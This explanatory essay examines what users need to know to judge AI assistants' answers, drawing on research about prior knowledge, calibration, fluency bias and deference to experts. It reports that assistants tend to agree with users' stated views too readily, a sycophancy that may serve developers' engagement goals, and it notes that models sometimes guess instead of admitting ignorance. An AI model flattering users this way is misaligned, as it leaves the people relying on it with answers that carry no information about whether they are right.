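# What Users Need to Know to Interpret and Question AI Recommendations

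## What judging AI advice requires

People now ask AI assistants many everyday questions, about symptoms, contracts, code and films, and then have to decide how to use the answers. These assistants are chatbots that run on a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study how well people do this, and much of the disagreement is about what a person needs to know beforehand.

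*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) separates the information a system needs to produce an answer from the information a person needs to check it. The paper introduces an experiment with the example of someone asking an assistant which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The assistant finds a passage about the film, answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows the passage as support. Vikander was in the film, but she is Swedish. The passage doesn't mention this, so a reader who doesn't already know it can't tell from the screen that the answer is wrong.

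Careful reading will not close that gap. The reader here understood the question, the answer and the evidence but lacked one fact about the world, and nothing on the screen indicated that anything was missing.

### Five steps and four kinds of knowledge

People take five steps to use an answer, though they rarely notice. They ask the question, understand the answer, judge whether it is right, decide how much weight it deserves, and fit it with what they already believe.

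The steps draw on four kinds of knowledge. Subject knowledge is what a person knows about the field a question belongs to, such as medicine or law. Situational knowledge is what they know about their own circumstances and aims. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. Knowledge of one's own limits is a sense of where one's understanding of a subject ends. Psychologists treat it as part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.

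A hypothetical patient has had a dry cough for a month. It began two weeks after she started taking tablets for high blood pressure. Some blood-pressure tablets cause a dry cough. If she doesn't know that, she will probably ask an AI which cough syrup works best, and she may get an excellent answer without learning that her tablets could be the cause.

Research has long found that people need some knowledge of a subject to ask questions about it. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, noticed that beginners asked little at a seminar meant for them, while the experts in the room took over the discussion. They then had sixty students read a manual for a computer text editor and voice every question that came to mind. Half of the students had first had a short training session on a similar editor. With an easy manual, the novices asked about 21 questions each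 and the trained students 6.5. With a hard manual, the novices asked about 16 and the trained students about 19. That last difference is small in the raw counts, and nobody answered the students while they read, which makes the setting quite different from a chat with an assistant. But the pattern fits the idea that people ask most when they know enough to notice what they don't know. Van der Meij, in *Question asking*, found a related effect in fifth-graders. When they had to make up their own questions, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones.

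The patient's question also needs to include the tablets and the dates, which only she knows. People often know more about their own case than they think to mention. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch et al., 2023) gives the example of an email to a senior colleague. Someone writing it unaided adopts the right tone without putting it into words, but to have an assistant write it, they must spell out who the colleague is and what tone would suit.

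The user also has to understand the answer. Being told that a dry cough is a known effect of ACE inhibitors (a common class of blood-pressure drug) helps a patient who can find out whether her tablets belong to that class. Other parts of an answer, such as a confidence label, require AI literacy. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight AI users about labels that state how confident a chatbot is. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. Several switched between readings within a single interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they do show that people can interpret a label such as "85%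 confident" in different ways.

A user who understands an answer must still decide whether to accept it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) describes two checks that people run on what others tell them, one on the content of the claim and one on its source. People judge whether an answer is right by checking its content against what they already believe. This requires subject knowledge and, more often than one might think, situational knowledge. If the patient's cough had begun before she took the first tablet, she would need no medical knowledge to reject the answer that the tablets caused it.

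Users who check an AI's answer against what they already believe can only use the beliefs that come to mind. According to Sperber and colleagues, understanding a claim activates a small set of related beliefs, and people check the claim against those because searching everything they know would take far too long. A film fan might therefore know that Vikander is Swedish and still accept an answer that conflicts with that fact. Finding nothing wrong can also feel the same whether the answer is sound or the user knows too little to see the error, and only knowing the limits of one's own knowledge helps to distinguish the two. When users can't judge the content themselves, they have to consider the source and how much weight its answers deserve.

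When an answer clashes with a user's other beliefs, the user has to decide which belief to give up. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Hardly anyone qualifies by that age, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. The user may also revise their trust in the source. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave people expected and unexpected claims from more and less reliable speakers, including the unexpected claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. People gave more weight to claims from reliable speakers, but they also considered speakers less reliable when they said unexpected things. That is sensible as long as people's existing beliefs are sound. A person with firm but false ideas about medicine will find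 correct answers implausible, and will think less of a good adviser for giving them.

### Weighing an answer

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, makes the weighing step exact. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × (how often the adviser gives this answer when it is true ÷ how often the adviser gives it when it is false)

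Suppose the patient thinks there is a 30% chance that the tablets are causing her cough, which gives odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She asks an assistant that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the tablets are to blame, and it answers that they are. It gives that answer in 80% of the cases where the tablets are the cause and in 20% of the cases where they are not, so her odds multiply by 4, to about 1.71. The probability rises to 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 63%. This is lower than the assistant's 80% accuracy because it also takes into account the 30% she started from.

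Now suppose the assistant is weak on cases like hers. Perhaps it tends to repeat the suspicion in her question, so that it names the tablets as the cause in 90% of the cases where they are and in 60% of the cases where they are not. The same answer then multiplies her odds by only 1.5, to about 0.64, which is a probability of about 39%. Something else is still more likely to be the cause.

Assistants that agree too readily are a known problem. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, cite an experiment in which more than 90% of earlier language models' answers to philosophical questions matched the views users had described when introducing themselves. An assistant that agreed every time would give users no information about whether they were right, because its answer would multiply the odds by 1.

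The 30% comes from subject knowledge (such tablets can cause a cough, and in roughly how many people) and situational knowledge (when the cough began, whether anyone else in the house has one). Estimating the multiplier mostly takes AI literacy, and the hard part is deciding what counts as "cases like hers". An assistant has one success rate on medical questions in general, another on the side effects of common drugs, and perhaps a much lower one on questions from people who leave out half their history and hint at the answer they expect. No rule determines which rate to use, and choosing well also takes some subject knowledge, because the user has to recognise whether the case is ordinary or unusual.

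The patient also needs to know the limits of her own knowledge to judge how far to trust the 30%. If she guessed that figure, the 63% is a guess too, even if the arithmetic is correct. What she should do at 63% depends on her circumstances and aims. Calling the pharmacist takes little effort, while stopping the tablets on her own could be dangerous.

### Reliance, deference and calibration

Over-reliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance from trust because over-reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude. Someone short of time may act on an answer they only half trust. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better on questions the chatbot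 got right and worse on questions it got wrong. Participants who knew more about chatbots tended to do better when the chatbot was wrong.

These definitions depend on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, which can seem harsh. Passi and colleagues discuss a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, they have followed the best policy open to them. But if that answer is the one in 100,000 that is wrong, they have still over-relied. Some researchers would rather judge the person's policy, which should be to accept the AI's answer only when the AI is more likely than they are to be right. Most experimenters judge the outcome, which they can do because they know the right answers. Users at home don't know the right answers, so they can only choose a policy.

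Deference is adopting an adviser's answer because the adviser gave it, without judging its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treats taking a speaker's word as granting the speaker authority, because the hearer supposes that the speaker is better placed to settle the matter. It is often reasonable to defer, as most people do to their pharmacist. Over-reliance is different because it involves accepting a wrong answer, so deferring to a correct one does not count. A person can also over-rely without deferring, for example by checking a wrong answer against a false belief and accepting it because they agree.

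Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred answers a 70% chance of being correct, about seventy of them are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people's confidence in a model's answers matched the model's accuracy. They sorted the judgments into bands by confidence and found the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more judgments.

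If an assistant is right 60% of the time, a user who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. So Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, the chance that a person puts more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which users never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

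### Why fluency is a poor sign of accuracy

Most of those participants had no special knowledge of the questions, so they had little besides the prose to judge by. A person's fluency is some evidence that they know a subject, because people who don't usually struggle to talk about it at length. But a language model writes false paragraphs as fluently as true ones. If fluency is equally common in right and wrong answers, it multiplies the odds in the calculation above by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

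The way an answer is presented can make readers trust it more, even when the presentation is no evidence that the answer is correct. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, have long since been overtaken, but there is no obvious reason why better models would change how readers respond to length. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers with emphatic markers of certainty about 65% of the time. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive, after a long chain of AI-to-AI retellings. Readers trusted the retold versions of both more than the originals, by 0.7 and 1.2 points on a seven-point scale,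 although retelling adds no evidence. Speed may have a similar effect. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a finding that people judge an answer more correct because it appears sooner after the problem, and AI assistants answer quickly.

### The premise of assistance

The premise of AI advice is that a person and an AI together decide better than the person alone. Passi and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which the pair should do better than either does alone.

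The two standards require very different things of the user. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time without AI help, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. The person can reach 80% by copying every answer, without using any judgment, and the premise holds. To exceed 80%, they must sometimes overrule the assistant, and when they do, they must be right more often than it is. Even copying may yield less than 80% if the person words the question less well than the people who tested the assistant did.

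There are four main views on what users need to know for the premise to hold. One is that they need subject knowledge, because without it they cannot ask the right question or notice a wrong answer. Another is that they need only good evidence that the AI is reliable, just as a patient needs to know that a surgeon is qualified but not how to operate. A third is that general critical skills, such as checking sources and looking for reasons against an answer, are enough for any subject. The fourth is that the assistant can supply what users lack, for instance by asking the woman with the cough what tablets she takes, or by adding to its answer about the film that Alicia Vikander is Swedish.

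## The case for subject knowledge

*The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a book chapter on learning and the brain, argues that AI strengthens the case for memorising things we could look up, though many teachers have come to think this unnecessary. According to the chapter, people who already know a subject get a great deal from an AI assistant because they can evaluate its output, refine their requests and steer it. People who don't know the subject tend to mistake the assistant's fluency for their own understanding, and they accept plausible text without realising what is missing.

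### Expectation and surprise

The argument starts with the schema (plural schemata), an organised body of knowledge about a kind of thing or situation. Most adults have a schema for restaurants, in which people sit down, read a menu, order, eat and pay. It fills in unstated details, so if a friend says she ate out, we assume she paid. It also sets up expectations, so a diner would notice at once if the bill came before the menu.

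Oakley and colleagues describe someone who types 5 × 10 into a calculator and sees 500. A person who knows the multiplication tables expects 50, so the answer feels wrong and they check what they typed. Neuroscientists call this mismatch a prediction error and link it to dopamine, which helps the brain learn from the mistake, and to norepinephrine, which raises alertness. Someone who never learned the tables has no expectation to compare with the answer, so 500 looks fine. Oakley and colleagues imagine a nurse in this position who mistypes a number and gives ten times the right dose.

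The expectation doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a 20-kilogram child needs 300 milligrams. A pharmacist expects a figure very close to that. A parent who has given the child similar medicines expects something in the low hundreds, and a babysitter has no idea. If an assistant answers 3,000, the pharmacist and the parent both question it. If it answers 400, only the pharmacist does. The babysitter accepts either answer. Knowledge narrows the range of answers that a person finds unsurprising, so people who know more can notice smaller errors.

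All three could look up the dose. Oakley and colleagues call knowing where to find a fact a "pointer", and they argue that it can't replace a schema because it doesn't connect the fact to anything else. A pointer also doesn't give people a reason to doubt an answer, and they usually look something up because they already doubt it. They could look up every claim in every answer, but then asking the assistant would save them little work.

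The neuroscience in the chapter is about how people learn and remember, so applying it to the checking of AI answers is an inference, though a reasonable one. The nurse is an illustration rather than a recorded case. Surprise is also less dependable than the calculator example suggests. If a quiz asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, most people reply "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes it as very robust. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) reports that readers often pass over a mention of the Atlantic as the largest ocean, even though they later show that they know it is the Pacific.

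People miss the wrong name because it is closely related to the right one. Hardly anyone misses the error if the question asks about Nixon. Expertise weakens the illusion, and Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people catch more of these errors when errors are common. This is a problem for users of a good assistant, because its errors are rare. People need knowledge in memory to be surprised by an error, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will be. The errors closest to the truth are the easiest to miss, and "Alicia Vikander" was one of these, since she is an actress and was in the film.

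### A separate claim about IQ scores

Oakley and colleagues also make a far more contested claim in the chapter, connecting a fall in IQ scores with schools that turned away from memorisation and with the spread of calculators, computers and the internet. Average scores rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In several rich countries they then began to fall among people born after the mid-1970s, in Norway by up to seven points a generation. In one abstract of the chapter, Oakley and colleagues present their account as the first neuroscience-based explanation of the decline, but in the chapter itself they are more careful, saying that correlation isn't causation and that several causes probably interact.

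Younger siblings score lower on average than older ones, which points to a cause in the environment rather than in genes. In France, scores fell most on vocabulary, comprehension and general information, while processing speed rose slightly. One would expect this pattern if people memorised less, but also if they read less, and the scores do not measure how much anyone relied on a device. Chatbots cannot explain the decline, because it began among people who left school decades before chatbots existed.

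The case for subject knowledge doesn't depend on whether IQ scores are falling. A nurse who doesn't know what dose to expect would miss a dosing error even in a country where IQ scores were rising. And even if calculators had lowered IQ scores, it would not follow that patients need to know some medicine to use medical advice. The chapter's argument that AI use hinders learning is a separate claim about whether people will continue to have the knowledge they need.

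### Experiments on prior knowledge

Older experiments on reading and memory give the view better support. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) tested whether topic knowledge or general reading skill matters more. They gave 624 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils a test of baseball knowledge, which teachers read aloud so that poor readers would not lose marks. They then chose 64 of them and formed four groups of 16: good readers who knew baseball, good readers who didn't, poor readers who did and poor readers who didn't. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts. After each part, the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and then retold it.

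| Group | Correct moves (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high baseball knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 |
| Poor readers, high baseball knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 |
| Good readers, low baseball knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers, low baseball knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 |

Poor readers who knew baseball did far better than good readers who didn't. Recht and Leslie found no statistically significant effect of reading ability, but good readers scored higher than poor readers both among pupils who knew baseball and among those who didn't, and with groups of only 16 the study could have missed a real difference. Knowing baseball made less difference when pupils sorted sentences by importance. Those who knew the game matched the experts' choices on about 7.6 sentences out of 16, and the others on about 6.4. The experiment tested how well pupils understood and remembered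 a correct text, so it is better evidence about whether users can follow an answer than about whether they can spot a false one.

People also need to have the relevant knowledge in mind when they need it. InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* describes an experiment in which 52 people heard a passage about washing clothes that begins by advising them to "arrange things into different groups". Eighteen people learned the topic before they heard the passage, 17 learned it afterwards and 17 never did. Presumably nearly all of them knew how to do laundry, but this knowledge helped only those who had the topic in mind while they listened. Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study* reports that in a companion experiment with another passage, people who had the context beforehand recalled 8.0 ideas out of 14 and people without it recalled 3.6.

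This result gives only limited support to the case for subject knowledge. The words "washing clothes" were enough to make the passage clear, and an assistant can easily supply a cue that short. But the cue would not have helped a reader who had never seen laundry done.

### Knowing what to ask

An assistant can only answer the question it gets, which creates a difficulty at least as old as Plato's *Meno*. Meno argues that nobody can enquire into anything, because a man who knows has no need to, and one who doesn't know cannot, since "he does not know the very subject about which he is to enquire". *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning* (Petrie, 1981) treats this as the basic problem of education. In *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... or Can You?*, Hirsch (2000) made a more practical version of the argument against schools that taught all-purpose skills such as analysing and problem solving and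 assumed pupils would pick up the facts along the way. As Oakley and colleagues summarise him, a novice without background facts can't frame a proper question or plan a search. They also cite a 1987 experiment by Miller and Gildea, in which children looked up unfamiliar words and then wrote nonsensical sentences with them because they misread the definitions.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers. The undergraduates formed groups such as "rotational things" and blocks on slopes. The doctoral students grouped problems that called for the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when one involved a spring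 and another a slope. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

Careless reading was not the undergraduates' trouble. In a related test by Chi and colleagues, novices and graduate students circled largely the same words when asked which ones helped them judge how hard a problem was. But when two physicists explained how they chose an approach, they named features not stated in the text, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of outside forces. Two novices given the same task, both with an A in mechanics, named things like friction and gravity.

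One of these problems described a block falling onto a spring and asked for the spring's maximum compression. A physicist thought of energy as soon as she read that the block was dropped from a height. A novice recalled the formulas for the force of gravity and the force of a spring, and mistakenly set them equal. This gives the spring's compression when the block eventually comes to rest, not its maximum compression. An assistant would have given him the right formulas if he had asked, but he would still have got the wrong answer.

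The woman whose cough began after she started new tablets is in much the same position when she asks about cough syrup. She has grouped her problem with colds and sore throats, based on its most visible feature. A pharmacist would group it with new symptoms that follow a new medicine, and would then want to know when she took the first tablet, which she has no reason to mention.

Experts and novices differ less sharply than Chi and colleagues suggested. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer) reports that attempts to repeat the study frequently fail, because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that superficial similarities misled experts too, though experts mostly relied on the underlying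 principles. Partial knowledge also makes Meno's dilemma much less of a problem, since a beginner can ask a clumsy question, learn something from the reply and ask a better one.

### How much knowledge is enough?

People mostly ask for advice about things they don't understand. If they had to understand a subject before they could use advice on it, advice would be useful mainly to those who needed it least. Nobody has time to learn medicine, tax law and plumbing. A strict requirement to understand the subject first would also rule out most advice from people.

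Oakley and colleagues take a less strict view. They accept that people with sound schemata can leave details to a device, but they want everyone to memorise a set of basics: arithmetic facts, vocabulary, scientific terms, historical dates and formulas. Their defenders can therefore reply that a modest base of knowledge is enough. The strength of that reply depends on what "modest" means, and there is some evidence on that.

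O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, tested 3,534 American high-school students on their knowledge of ecology and then on their understanding of texts about it. Among students who scored below about 59% on the knowledge test, those who knew more understood the texts hardly any better (the slope linking the two scores was 0.18), but above that threshold comprehension rose steeply with knowledge (a slope of 0.81). Knowing a few facts about a subject may therefore help readers little until they know enough to connect them, although the study compared different students and did not follow anyone as they learned.

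The 59% threshold is less demanding than it sounds. For much of the knowledge test, students had to decide which of 44 words related to ecosystems, and guessing would get about half of them right. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension* adds that recognising "habitat" and "species" as relevant predicted comprehension better than recognising "bioremediation" or "fauna". Students' knowledge of a different topic could not fully explain the pattern, so people seem to need some knowledge of each field, not just general knowledge.

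A little knowledge may also help people ask better questions. In their experiment with text-editor manuals, Miyake and Norman gave the trained students only 25 to 50 minutes of practice, learning to print, delete and add a line of text. After the researchers adjusted for how talkative each person was, these students asked nearly 50% more questions about the hard manual than the novices did. The researchers counted the questions but did not grade them, so this doesn't show that the questions were good.

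Chi's results with undergraduates suggest otherwise. After a semester of mechanics, the students still sorted problems by whether they involved slopes or springs. People seem to need relatively little knowledge to follow an answer, but much more to recognize what kind of problem they have. How much they need to catch an error depends on the error. In the example of the child's dose, a parent with a rough idea of the right amount could tell that 3,000 milligrams was wrong, but not that 400 was.

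Some facts are far more useful than others, which is the best hope for the modest version of the view. The patient with the cough could ask a better question without any pharmacology if she knew that a new medicine can cause a new symptom, which is true of many drugs and takes a moment to learn. Knowing this, she would probably mention the tablets, but it would not help her notice if the assistant then blamed the wrong one.

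## The case for relying on evidence of reliability

A patient who can't judge a diagnosis may still have good reasons to believe the doctor who made it. If the same holds for AI, users who don't know a subject can rely on an assistant's answers as long as they have good reasons to think it is usually right about that subject.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gave a philosophical defence of this kind of trust. He began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

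Suppose an expert has investigated a question that a layperson lacks the training to investigate. The layperson can't tell whether the expert's evidence is good, and may not even understand it. Hardwig held that the layperson can still rationally believe the expert, provided they have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

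Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

He advises that laypeople may raise objections but should let the expert decide whether those objections matter, because only the expert understands the methods involved. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his problem. This seriously challenges the idea that a modest base of knowledge protects people, because a patient who has learned a little medicine may use it to overrule a doctor who knows far more.

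Hardwig allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, and that if the experts are divided, it may be best to suspend belief. He also admitted that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks. They can ask other experts to vouch for someone, but then they are relying on those experts too. He argues that people should defer to experts, but he doesn't give them much help in finding one.

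### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig went too far in calling a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman imagined a driver in a parked car with his eyes closed, who hears someone nearby describing the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions. If he then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he loses that reason because of what he has learned about the speaker.

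Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that people face nearly the same problem when choosing between AI systems. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

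Arguments are hard for a novice to use, because much of what experts tell each other is "esoteric", meaning that outsiders can't check whether it is true. But a novice can watch a debate, and if one expert answers every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman considered quick and smooth replies a much weaker sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can produce them too.

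Even the stronger sign is weak evidence when it comes from an AI assistant, because a language model asked for a rebuttal will nearly always produce one, whichever side it is defending. Having one assistant criticise another's answer can still be useful if it turns up a fact that the user can check, but the user learns very little from which assistant gives the final rebuttal. Arguments may also persuade people for the wrong reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links the step-by-step reasoning that some models display to people being more willing to defer to them.

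Degrees, licences and references are third-party appraisals of people. The nearest equivalents for AI are exam scores, independent tests and approval by regulators. An exam score probably tells us less about a model than about a person. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually also learned to take a patient's history, because medical schools teach both. A model's score is good evidence of how well it answers questions like those in the exam, but weaker evidence of how well it responds to a worried person's incomplete message. The company may also have replaced the model since the test.

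Goldman thought that interests were often among the easiest things for a novice to discover. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. That seems too generous for commercial chatbots. A chatbot earns no fees, but its developer benefits if people enjoy the answers and come back, which may be one reason assistants agree with users too readily. A novice can also ask whether the developer itself ran the tests it advertises.

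### When several assistants agree

If a user doubts one assistant's answer and asks another, agreement between the two can be weaker evidence than it appears. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, his followers' agreement gives you no further evidence, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is.

A second opinion that agrees with the first multiplies the odds again. The multiplier is how often the second adviser agrees when the first is right, divided by how often it agrees when the first is wrong. For the patient with the dry cough, one assistant that was right 80% of the time had raised the chance that her tablets were the cause from 30% to 63%. Suppose a second, equally accurate assistant gives the same answer.

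If the two make their mistakes independently, the second agrees in 80% of the cases where the first is right and 20% of the cases where the first is wrong. Her odds multiply by 4 again, and the probability rises to 87%. If the second always gives the same answer as the first, her odds multiply by 1 and the probability stays at 63%. If their mistakes partly overlap, the second might agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. The second is still right 80% of the time overall, but her odds multiply by only 1.5, and the probability rises to 72%.

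AI assistants probably belong somewhere in between. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models, so a common mistake in that text can turn up in several assistants. When two assistants give the same answer, the patient can't tell how much of the agreement comes from shared training.

Goldman showed that a second adviser's agreement adds nothing if the adviser agrees with the first just as often when the first is wrong as when it is right, even if they agree only 40% of the time. A few independent advisers can therefore outweigh a larger number who depend on each other. The second adviser needs some separate way to reach the answer, or at least has to examine the first one's reasons critically. A pharmacist who looks at the patient's tablets has a separate way. An assistant that finds the leaflet for those tablets has a partly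 separate one, and would be a better second opinion than an assistant that answers from the same general training as the first.

### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but a novice seems to need expert knowledge to tell whether an expert was right in the past.

He answered that a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, people can conclude that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy themselves. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation for repeated success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses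 among tens of thousands of medicines.

A user could keep a record of an assistant's answers in this way, but published tests cover far more questions than one person can. Some measure how often a model guesses. They take the questions the model failed to answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting it didn't know. The invented figures below show why this matters to someone who can't check the answers.

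| Result on 100 questions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 27 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 36 |
| Guessing rate | 90% | 10% |
| Share of its answers that are right | 72% | 94% |

Assistant A gets more questions right, and an expert who can reject its mistakes might prefer it. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong is better off with assistant B. The case for relying on evidence of reliability is strongest here, because the novice can work this out from the table without understanding any of the questions.

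### Should an authority's answer replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is so much more reliable than that person on a subject that the person has reason to defer to it. Philosophers disagree about what the person should then do with their own opinion.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. The main argument for preemption, as Lange presents it, is that when a source has a reliably better track record than yours, adopting its view gives you the best chance of being right. Mixing in your own reasons risks leading you away from the better answer, unless you can tell which of the source's answers to overrule.

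Lange thinks that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities. They already give reliable advice, and in some narrow fields they are more accurate than human experts. They can also find patterns in data that no person could, so their relationship to users is much like that of experts to laypeople. But he argues that people should not let the advice of even these systems replace their own reasons.

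Lange also objects that no authority considers everything, and users sometimes have a reason that it missed. A good record makes this worse, because users may assume that the system has already taken their reason into account. He also worries about people who have learned to trust a bad authority. Preemption requires them to set aside the doubts that might free them, and AI systems can shape what people see in ways they don't notice. Finally, when a system gives a verdict without reasons, users have nothing to replace the reasons they gave up, so a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis this way no longer has a medical argument for it.

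The objection about missed reasons is the most convincing. The worry about bad authorities is real, but people who have trusted a bad authority for years will have learned many of their own reasons from it, so keeping those reasons may not free them from its influence. The complaint about verdicts without reasons applies better to image classifiers than to chatbots, which give reasons whenever users ask, although those reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer.

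Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which a person weighs an authority's judgment together with all their other reasons. In his version, users defer to an AI authority by default. They hold back if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or if they have a reason of their own that the system plausibly didn't account for.

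A defender of preemption could accept much of that list. A system is not an authority outside its field, and evidence of recurring errors is a reason to doubt that it is one at all. When two authorities disagree, both views require some way of choosing between them. The two views differ most clearly over the user's own reasons.

Suppose a woman photographs a mole and sends the picture to a system that has done well in clinical trials. Of the moles people send in, 5% are cancerous, and the system correctly classifies about 90% of the cancerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. It classifies hers as harmless, which lowers the chance of cancer from 5% to about 0.6%. But she also knows the mole has doubled in size since the spring, which a single photograph can't show. Suppose such growth is nine times as common in cancerous moles as in harmless ones, and is unrelated to the system's mistakes.

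On the preemption view, the system's answer replaces her worry, and she should believe the chance is 0.6%. On the total evidence view, she should multiply the odds by nine, which brings the chance back to 5%. Many people who would not see a doctor at 0.6% would see one at 5%.

A defender of preemption can reply that she should consider how often the system is right when it calls a fast-growing mole harmless, rather than its good record on moles in general. With these figures, about one in twenty of those fast-growing moles is cancerous, so both views would lead to the same conclusion. But that figure may be unpublished, and she would look for it only if she already suspected that growth mattered.

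### Is an AI system like an expert?

Hardwig and Goldman wrote about people, and philosophers disagree about whether their arguments extend to AI. Ross argues in *AI and the expert* (2024) that they can. Experts often can't explain their judgments in terms laypeople would follow, yet most of us think it reasonable to defer to them. Ross suggests that our relation to some opaque AI systems may be similar enough for the same standard to apply.

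Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects this kind of argument, disputing the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that non-experts may trust blindly in the same way. In her talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also called it unscrupulous to present AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They think Boisseau's objections fail and suggest that an AI system could be both an expert and a scientific instrument.

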